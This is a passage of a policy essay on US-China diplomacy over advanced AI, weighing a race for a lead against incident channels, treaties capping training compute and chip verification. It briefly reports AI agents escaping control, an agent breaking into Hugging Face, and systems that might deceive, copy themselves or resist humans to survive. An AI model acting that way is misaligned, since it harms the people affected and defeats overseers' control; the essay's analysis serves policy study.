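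In the 2024 plan, the lead gave democracies a means of pressure. In the 2026 essay, it also gives them time to work on safety, but they can't safely slow down by more than the length of their lead. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But Kumari cites a Fortune report that American companies are months ahead of Chinese ones in performance. If so, democracies can't slow down by a year without losing their lead unless they first extend it or reach an understanding with China.

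Another difficulty is that he worries a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, while the wider lead that is supposed to make negotiation easier would take years to build. A government that accepted both estimates would want a way to talk to Beijing about runaway agents long before it had much extra leverage.

Seeking a lead may also make later talks harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has labelled it a "grave danger". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that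 the competition has already hindered work on an international safety framework. This claim is plausible but hard to show, because distrust between the two governments could explain both the competition and the lack of a framework.

### The view in Washington

According to Kumari, President Trump opposed calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a more specific argument on 20 November 2026, after returning from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Presumably he meant that more capable models would find and fix vulnerabilities before less capable ones could exploit them.

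A lead of this kind would help against a Chinese attack. It would do little to help a Chinese official work out why an American model had broken into a Chinese network, and the most capable models are the most likely to cause such an incident. Bessent still saw value in some agreement alongside a lead. In the same interview, he praised Trump and Xi for agreeing that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and said that this had nothing to do with competition.

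Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that talks can achieve much. According to VOA, he told a panel at the council that the limited results of the Trump-Xi summit in September 2026 may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. The United States has an advantage in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the US advantage.

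A small survey supports his pessimism. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. He found many of them through his own contacts, so the ratings mean little by themselves, but the former officials were less hopeful than the other group about nearly every topic. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software.

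Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go furthest in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect China to sign agreements, ignore them at home and benefit while American companies comply. They also think inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They propose instead that the United States advance as fast as it can while denying China and its allies chips, chip-making tools, software and talent as broadly as possible.

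Most of this is an argument against binding limits. A hotline, unlike a cap, sets no limit for a government to break, although the government can still leave calls unanswered or lie. The case against talks themselves depends on showing that they have drawbacks even when they produce no treaty.

### What early talks might cost

**Concessions on chips.** Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Chinese delegates made clear in Geneva that Beijing wants that access. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing secures better terms by saying it is behind, as it did when joining the World Trade Organization and in cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. Washington now believes that both put American companies at a disadvantage.

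Kimmel replies that the two governments already discuss export controls in economic channels and should keep them there. The evidence so far supports him. On 16 November 2026, four days before Bessent's interview, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence. But this is only one episode, and a scandal involving Nvidia had made chip sales politically sensitive. Kimmel's position will face a harder test if Washington badly wants something from Beijing.

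**Leaked knowledge.** Aschenbrenner thinks someone could pass on the recipe for an advanced model in a one-hour call, and that Chinese engineers have the skill to use it. Dodge and Hochberg point to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Some of the technology it provided and some of the people it trained ended up in nuclear weapons programmes.

But Atoms for Peace was meant to share technology, whereas an incident channel would carry warnings. China also has easier ways to learn American secrets. Aschenbrenner expects it to steal them from poorly protected laboratories. In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model to copy another's performance. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Dodge and Hochberg cite a leak through an AI dialogue. The risk of a leak would rise if the governments exchanged detailed incident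 records. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long a channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Kimmel reports a related complaint from American hawks that long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which Beijing wants to preserve in some areas. For example, American officials might postpone a new chip restriction for fear of disrupting the next meeting.

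Talks have this effect only if they lead one side to hold back. Neither the Geneva meeting nor the Lima statement limited what any laboratory could build, and the November restrictions came while the new dialogue was under way. It is also unclear which country delay would favour. Amodei expects that strict controls would widen the American lead over three to five years, so delay would favour the United States as long as the controls held.

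Dodge and Hochberg give a similar figure, citing estimates that the chip bottlenecks have a half-life of five to ten years. They think the longer end is achievable with proper enforcement. They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing this figure, so the figure needs checking against the studies they cite. They also say current enforcement has gaps that let Chinese customers use restricted chips through cloud services. If they are right, the United States could lose its advantage with or without talks.

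An agreement might lead Americans to relax while China kept developing AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars and what they call the Soviet Union's extremely poor record of compliance. Vague language increases the risk. Kimmel notes that Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI could refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. He also points to the short-lived 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft, whose terms depended on each government's intent.

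The Versailles example supports a narrower conclusion than Dodge and Hochberg draw. By their own account, the other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond, so reassuring words had not deceived them. A channel for reporting incidents also requires less trust than a disarmament treaty does. None of these authors offers evidence that talks on AI have made American officials complacent. Bessent praised an agreement with Xi and called for a continued lead in the same interview, which is slight evidence against complacency, though it could take years to appear.

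If Chinese leaders do not yet see AGI as a priority, sending a senior American delegation to discuss it might persuade them to race for it. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet recognized the importance of AGI, and expected it to make extraordinary efforts to compete once it did. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that the Chinese were still less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans.

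The United States has already given China many reasons to think so. Aschenbrenner himself expected soaring revenues and enormous data centres to alert the party, and diplomats cannot hide these. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested. He says that Chinese technologists watch the American industry closely, and that Anthropic's Mythos model impressed many of them "to the point of despair". He thinks they fell behind because they lacked computing power.

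No one has shown that talks made Beijing race harder. Participants say the Chinese delegates in Geneva were unmoved by American fears about runaway AI. This is weak evidence that talks don't encourage racing, because a warning about danger is less tempting than a promise of power. It does suggest that what American officials say about AGI matters more than whether they hold a meeting. When a president says publicly that whoever wins AI wins, that gives China more reason to race than a delegate's account of how an AI agent escaped from a test.

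### Faster progress as a way out of uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks technical progress might provide some of the clarity that others seek from talks. *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter in the Perry World House collection of September 2025, starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer makes other states feel less safe. Those states cannot tell whether a new capability is for defence or attack, so they assume the worst and build up in response. Kreps blames this kind of uncertainty for the repeated crises of 1945 to 1962, in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

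AI makes the dilemma worse because states can see little of a rival's data and code. Kreps calls the period when states must guess at each other's progress the "pre-AGI zone", and thinks it is more dangerous than the arrival of AGI. The longer it lasts, the more chances states have to miscalculate. Faster development would shorten it, provided that rivals could see roughly how far each had come.

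She also expects AGI to be useful in a crisis. A government could use it to model what a blockade would do or how a rival might interpret a threat. If systems in different countries ran these simulations under shared rules, their forecasts might agree closely enough for diplomats to work from them, and leaders would then be less likely to misread each other.

Her argument rests on two stated assumptions. The first is that development is moderately transparent, so other governments can see signs such as published test results and the scale of training. The second is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, in which case even a large acceleration would leave many years of ambiguity. If AGI is much closer, that period is already short, and acceleration could not shorten it by much.

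Transparency is the harder condition to meet. Kreps concedes that a country may lose out if it is open while its rival is secretive, and suggests that states could track computing power, audit hardware and monitor energy use. But rivals would have to agree on what to disclose and how to interpret the evidence, which would require talks. Her Cold War example is also compatible with diplomacy, since the Moscow-Washington hotline followed soon after the crises she describes.

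Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, sees speed as the danger. AI companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months before release. By 2025, he reports, outside testers had between a few days and a few weeks. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change but thinks competition also contributed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Brundage's evidence is more about how careful companies are than how open they are, so it does not refute Kreps directly. But a company that shortens its tests to stay ahead also has less to publish about how its model behaves, and published evaluations are one of the signs she relies on.

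### Riding it out

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it, but to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders. Frelinger and Mueller are especially worried about the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race.

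The argument draws on the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, made the nuclear rivalry more stable because they could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so there was less to gain from attacking first. In AI, a country that could absorb a cyberattack and restore its data centres would have less to fear from a rival's breakthrough. Its leaders could wait for the facts, even if they did not trust what the rival's leaders told them by phone.

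Washington can start this strategy without Chinese consent, which is an advantage over talks. The strategy also suits people who have no idea when AGI will arrive, because stronger networks are useful regardless. But even with resilient networks, officials may not know whether an attack was deliberate. Resilience also depends on defenders keeping pace with rapidly changing weapons, which nobody can guarantee.

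Some protective measures could add to suspicion. In his Perry World House chapter, Karl Mueller, one of the strategy's two authors, lists hardening and concealing AGI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack. A concealed facility is harder to hit, but it also leaves a rival guessing, which Kreps thinks is the main danger. If the United States moved its best computers underground, it would have a good reason to explain to China what it was doing.

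### What this camp accepts about talks

Most people who want a lead first do not reject all contact with China. Aschenbrenner wants an eventual settlement and concedes that surviving the Cold War depended too much on luck. Amodei suggests that first agreements with Beijing could cover biological weapons and pre-release testing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, but also preparing now for diplomacy and developing tools to verify agreements. Those preparations take time, so a government that waited until its lead was secure might have leverage but no agreement ready to propose.

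McGuire doubts how much the US-China relationship can support, but he accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. Exchanging warnings does not require China to stop trying to catch up or the United States to give up its lead. His main objection therefore applies to bargaining over limits, and he could support an incident channel without changing his other views. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, write that restricting China's access to the technology will not involve its cooperation, and their plan gives Beijing no role.

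## The case that talks without binding limits are not enough

Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, who give Beijing no role, advocates of binding limits give it a central one because they think the race between the United States and China is itself the danger. An incident channel lets a government explain an accident afterwards, but it does not reduce the competitive pressure that Brundage partly blames for shorter testing.

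The facts support part of this case. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue and incident channel Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 do not restrain either country's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement. The article does not count this as a failure, because it judges them as confidence-building measures. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) is more critical. It contrasts the channel's lack of verification with a declaration that 22 political leaders had signed a few days earlier, around the UN General Assembly. The declaration called for mandatory testing of advanced models, common standards, and possibly a UN body to check compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

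A US-China channel can be worth having even if the AI race continues, as the Moscow-Washington hotline was during the nuclear arms race. The case for binding limits is stronger for crises in which a call would not help, such as an AI system escaping and its makers being unable to shut it down. People who think such a crisis is likely tend to regard a hotline as a poor substitute for prevention.

### A treaty against superintelligence

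In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. They consider this reason enough to stop development until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

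The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so companies have already done runs large enough to fall under the ban. People could keep using existing models.

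A cap on computation would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The transformer design behind today's language models alone cut it to about a seventh. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, although its drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

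Verification starts with chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the legal limit. A thousand would take 12 days, and 100,000 less than three hours. To find hidden clusters, governments would combine sales records, satellite images, electricity data, and information from spies and whistleblowers.

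Small clusters would be the hardest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, relies on a single analysis for its claim that open research can detect a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s. That analysis does not establish the smallest site that could be found. Yet 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in little more than a day. The overview also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and how they would respond to a violation.

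Research doesn't require a conspicuous building, so it is even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues propose encouraging whistleblowers and interviewing the people able to do the research, who they estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that work on verification could itself serve as a guide for evaders.

If a country cheated, the others would usually begin with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The signatories would promise in advance not to treat such action as a provocation if it was necessary and proportionate. A nuclear-armed government would probably not keep this promise after an airstrike on its territory. The two governments would also disagree about whether the evidence justified the strike. They would need a crisis channel under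 such a treaty at least as much as in an unrestrained race.

### From a first meeting to a treaty

The treaty can be compatible with early talks. Its drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist, and they describe how the two countries might reach it in stages. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They would rule out certain uses and, building on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons, promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would also start tracking chips and studying ways to verify limits. In the second stage, senior AI and cybersecurity officials would get secure lines to each other. The governments would exchange confidential yearly reports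 on their most consequential systems and warn each other before very large training runs. They would negotiate caps and test verification methods only in the third stage, and a formal treaty would follow in the fourth.

Someone who wants only a hotline could support much of the first two stages, and the channel agreed in September 2026 would fit into the second. The third stage is harder to accept, because a government gives up fairly little by announcing a training run, whereas a cap might force it to cancel the run. Scher and colleagues expect governments to accept more as their concern about AI grows, but nothing in the first two stages guarantees that their concern will grow.

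Slow progress would also make the eventual cap less useful. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary took almost five years. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, over five years it falls by a factor of 3^5, or 243. A model that needs 10^24 operations today would then need only about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the treaty would start monitoring. Negotiators would need a much lower cap, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters. Early talks could therefore lead towards a treaty but take too long for this one to work.

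### Other ways to bind the two countries

In 2025, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post called on Trump and Xi to sign a conditional AI safety treaty. It would restrict development only if models came close to posing a global threat, as judged by a network of national AI safety institutes expanded to include China. The condition makes the treaty easier to sign, because a government that thinks AGI is far off gives up little for now. But the institutes would have to notice the danger in time. Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities.

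The "contain and verify" proposal is addressed to Americans who want to win the race. Even if the United States built AGI first and did so safely, China could still build its own later. A Chinese system that could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally would be a serious threat, however good the American system was. Washington would therefore need to keep China from ever reaching certain abilities and to confirm that it had stopped trying. Beijing has the same interest in restraining the United States. So even the winner would need a way to verify the other side's restraint, and the same methods could be used to slow the race beforehand. The proposal concedes, however, that China might yield only to a dominant American lead.

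*AI 2040*, a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, also called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments negotiate a slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time over safety without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the Americans could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at sites they could audit, and China would have similar access in America.

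That leaves up to 1.5 per cent unaudited. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, that could be as many as 15,000, enough to break the 10^24 limit in less than a day. Whether such a run would matter depends on how far ahead the permitted systems were.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that either country would accept such close inspection. Their chapter of the Perry World House collection places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The economy and the military both use AI widely, often in the same form, so inspectors who saw enough to rule out cheating would also see commercial and military secrets. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant, by contrast, and learn little about the host's conventional forces. A cap on every large training run avoids part of this problem because inspectors would not have to tell military uses from civilian ones, but they would still be inside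 the data centres.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI. Military AI might carry a digital watermark or run on separate hardware. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since governments are major customers and could choose to buy only from members. These rules would not slow the race. They might make accidents easier to interpret, because a properly marked military system would be harder to confuse with a company's runaway agent, but a government planning a secret attack would leave the mark off.

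The cartel could last only if cheating brought a small, brief advantage and the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. Scher and colleagues think instead that a superintelligence under someone's control might give that person or group unrivalled power. In that case, the commitment problem would undermine the cartel just as AI became most dangerous. There is less need for a ban if Vaynman and Volpe are right.

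### Would a country that is behind agree?

Kimmel thinks supporters of proposals like Plan A are wrong to use arms control as a historical parallel. China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating controls while it is behind, and he expects it to treat AI the same way. Beijing may see such a deal as a covert attempt to contain its rise. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for nuclear control in 1946, which fits his argument.

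Transparency could be especially awkward for China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. If China declared its chips honestly, it would show Washington where US export controls had failed. Unless the treaty dealt with those controls first, this would help the United States tighten them.

Treaty advocates can reply that an agreement could offer China better terms than it has now. The article in the South China Morning Post proposed replacing US hardware controls with joint governance of computing power "on equal terms". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead would also count for less in new models if neither country could train above 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues list its loss among the costs of their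 plan. But the United States would keep its existing models and its larger stock of chips, which would help it if the agreement collapsed.

Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing America would also slow China. Moving first would also give Beijing less reason to suspect a trap. But if Kokotajlo is wrong about the dependence, China would catch up, a risk Amodei rejects.

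A government's willingness to be inspected can also change. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have found costly or intrusive, because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. If Chinese leaders came to fear uncontrolled AI more than staying behind, Kimmel's objection would be much weaker. It is still a good reason not to expect limits soon, whatever Beijing says about slowing AI, but it applies less to the first stages of the sequence, which require much less disclosure.

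### What the first meetings should be for

The disagreement begins with the agenda. Kimmel would start with a working group on a few topics where the two governments' interests mostly align, such as preventing terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. The group would first exchange information in ways that demand little of either government, then take on more as it succeeded. A treaty advocate would also want early meetings to prepare for verification, by exchanging the locations of large data centres or testing ways to monitor chips. The two agendas overlap, since Scher and colleagues also want the countries to agree on how to test models for biological risks. But monitoring chips would immediately raise the subject of export controls, which Kimmel wants to keep out of the talks.

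The camps also differ on whether modest talks create political will or use it up. Scher and colleagues expect talks to create it, because arms control has historically grown in stages. Kimmel hopes sharing information will prepare the way for more ambitious arrangements, but notes that either government might hold talks to look responsible or to stall binding rules.

The experience of 2026 does not settle the matter. By late November the two governments had agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and, at least orally, human involvement in major military operations, but not on any limits on AI development. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI (super intelligence), his administration's term for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The talks had not persuaded him to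 accept limits, but they had not made him less willing to accept them either, because he had already rejected international regulation many times.

Some of the pressure for limits came from outside the talks. A few days later, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that she was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about loss of control. One member's call is weak evidence, and a better test will be whether later rounds of the official dialogue produce figures on chips and notice of large training runs, or only schedule another meeting.

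## How Chinese officials and scholars see talks on advanced AI

The United States can get reliable figures on Chinese chips, or notice of large Chinese training runs, only if Beijing agrees to provide them. It is hard to judge whether Beijing would agree. Xiao noted in September 2026 that the Chinese government had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks, which left Americans to propose many of the topics. Chinese leaders mostly state principles, and detailed proposals come from scholars, who do not speak for the government but are often close to it. Xiao's institute, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries.

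### Xi and the foreign ministry

Xi made one of his most significant public statements on AI when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the speech, which state media published as *Full text* (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Right after the call for human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint Chinese officials usually direct at American restrictions.

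Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies knows of no earlier time when Xi specifically mentioned loss of control over AI. She writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the speech, that "controllable" has long been used in Chinese AI policy and can also refer to political control. "Loss of control" is newer, and she thinks it probably refers to systems that misbehave. But she finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the Western worry about alignment, namely that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. An essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power.

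*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI has a stake in that interpretation because it wants a treaty against superintelligence. The paper's quotation also omits Xi's wish for AI to develop "for good and for humanity" and for "precise and effective" oversight. With those words restored, the passage sounds more like a list of regulatory aims than an alarm.

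Meeting Trump at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Two Chinese ministries had already objected to the American chip rules of 16 November, but Xi evidently did not see the rules as a reason to stop discussing AI.

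The foreign ministry was cooler towards the American executives who wanted to slow down. Two days after Amodei published his essay, spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development. In the remarks Xinhua reported, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown and did not discuss Amodei's three steps.

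### "Safety" as a way to hold China back

State media were blunter than the ministry. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the Global Times, a party-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and argued that restrictions on AI could in practice limit China's technological progress. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, had already warned that safety talks might become another attempt at containment. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, takes that warning as a sign of Beijing's biggest concern before the talks.

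Not all state media take this line. Just before Trump's visit in May, the People's Daily, the party's official newspaper, listed "increasingly apparent" AI safety risks alongside climate change as a challenge the two countries share.

Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a long-established foreign policy think tank, argues in East View Press' *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* that some Americans portray China's AI industry as a security threat to justify containment. They need a justification, she writes, because blocking trade and scientific exchange is unpopular even inside the United States. Experts at CICIR can evidently hold this view and still believe the danger is real. In May 2026 the institution also published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies.

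Chinese readers have some grounds for the complaint, because Amodei argues for both safety and containment in the same essay. But his call for outside evaluators would apply to American companies straight away. The complaint is also too broad if officials can raise it against any safety proposal, including one that burdens American companies as much as Chinese ones.

Chinese organizations, like Washington, have acted against foreign AI on security grounds. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

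### Two warnings from Tsinghua

Xiao fears that if each government keeps answering the other's restrictions with its own, they could undo the dialogue they had just agreed to restart. On the American side, she lists restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and on internet-connected power inverters, and possible security reviews of Chinese AI models. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI firms, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards.

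The dispute over chips had not stopped the talks by late November. The first round took place in September, and the two presidents met again three days after the new chip rules. But the dispute may do slower, less visible damage. Xiao says that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some fear trouble with future travel if they take part in technical discussions. She wants safe venues, online or in third countries, where they can disagree openly.

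She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Washington would find this hard to accept, and American hawks already complain about such delays. A short pause would do little harm if the measure then went ahead. But if talks were frequent, an official could always use the next round as a reason to delay.

In a collection of papers that Tsinghua CISS published in June 2026, Xiao also warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for deliberate attacks as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. In September she added examples, such as a false warning or an unintended cyber operation, and said that governments might have too little time to find out whether an incident was deliberate before retaliating.

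Dong Ting, also at CISS, explains that mistrust between governments makes this worse because officials assume the worst about anything still unclear. Experts may need days or weeks to show that a convincing video made in minutes is fake. By then diplomats have protested and the public is angry, and a leader can hardly ask people to wait longer.

Neither scholar cites a case in which one government mistook another's AI failure for an attack. In the incident Xiao describes, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the breach. But a company handled that incident without any military or head of state being involved, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted if the American agent had broken into a Chinese bank.

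### How seriously Beijing takes AGI

China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the term AGI, Lu Chuanying writes in the same collection. In his account, the United States concentrates money and computing power in a few companies that try to build ever more capable models, with AGI as the goal. China puts more effort into applying AI across industry and public services, and into the computing networks this requires. Under the Chinese approach, general intelligence is a capability to spread through the economy, with no set endpoint. If officials think this way, a proposal to talk "before AGI" refers to a point that is not in their plans.

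Lu still takes AGI seriously, calling it a strategic issue that could change the distribution of power between countries. He admits that China's approach makes the timing of breakthroughs hard to predict. A missing word is also weak evidence of indifference, because a government can pursue or fear something under another name.

Chinese scientists have written about extreme risks from AI for years. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, searched Chinese sources for the usual term for AGI and for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found computer scientists at Peking University arguing that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, a leading network security expert, wrote in 2020 that AI systems that felt a need to defend their survival might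 fight humans.

They also quoted China's 2024 security requirements for generative AI, which contained a general caution to companies about models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The rule on political and moral content was more exact. It required companies to suspend a user who tried three times in a row, or five times in a day, to obtain illegal or "unhealthy" content.

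Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their study could not show how common such views were. They describe the scholars who worried about human extinction as an influential minority. The study covers only public statements and predates most of the events that matter now.

At that time China had announced no plans for a formal AI safety institute. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presents as its counterpart to the British and American institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That summer Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the party's Politburo on AI in April, publicly warned that self-improving AI could escape control, according to the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. His warning is more telling than most scientists' because he had so recently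 briefed the country's leaders, though outsiders don't know whether he gave them the same warning.

Thorbecke, citing Concordia's annual report, says that the number of papers on frontier AI safety published in China each month also rose, by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. She does not give the number of papers or say how much Chinese AI research grew overall, so safety's share of that research may not have risen. Papers by university scientists also do not show what ministers believe.

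A safety report from a major state-affiliated think tank is closer to official thinking. The think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The report predates Xi's July speech. By September 2026, China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, and a national standards committee had issued a third version of its AI safety framework, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment described the 2025 framework as non-binding but thought it might preview later technical standards and possibly regulations.

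Some industry leaders are also speaking more openly about AGI. Xiao notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie have both recently discussed it in public, along with safety testing and responsible release.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change to China's technical progress. She writes in the DigiChina collection that when Chinese models lagged, officials saw model safety as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that these models are approaching the frontier, Beijing has a reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The motive matters less for a first meeting than for a binding promise, because a government that only wants to look responsible may still name a contact person.

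This evidence suggests that China's leaders worry more about losing control of AI than they did in 2024. There is much less evidence that they expect AGI within a few years. American negotiators would therefore probably get further by proposing procedures for serious AI incidents, which both countries have now seen, than by asking China to prepare for AGI by a certain date.

### Trust first or procedures first

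In military relations with the United States, Chinese officials have traditionally held that political trust must come before crisis procedures. They see crises as the result of hostile policies, such as American support for Taiwan, and think the remedy is to change those policies. They also worry that making dangerous encounters safer might encourage more of them, because American ships and aircraft could operate near China at less risk. Procedures also require disclosure, which hurts a weaker side that benefits from keeping its rival uncertain. And a reassuring message is of little use if the government that receives it assumes bad faith.

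American officials usually argue that procedures matter most when trust is absent. Friendly governments can sort out an accident through their ordinary contacts, but rivals are more likely to misread one and have fewer people to ask about it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline while they still distrusted each other. Thorbecke applies this reasoning to AI. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect the United States and China to trust each other, but that each can learn enough about the other's fears and precautions to avoid using suspicion as an excuse for recklessness.

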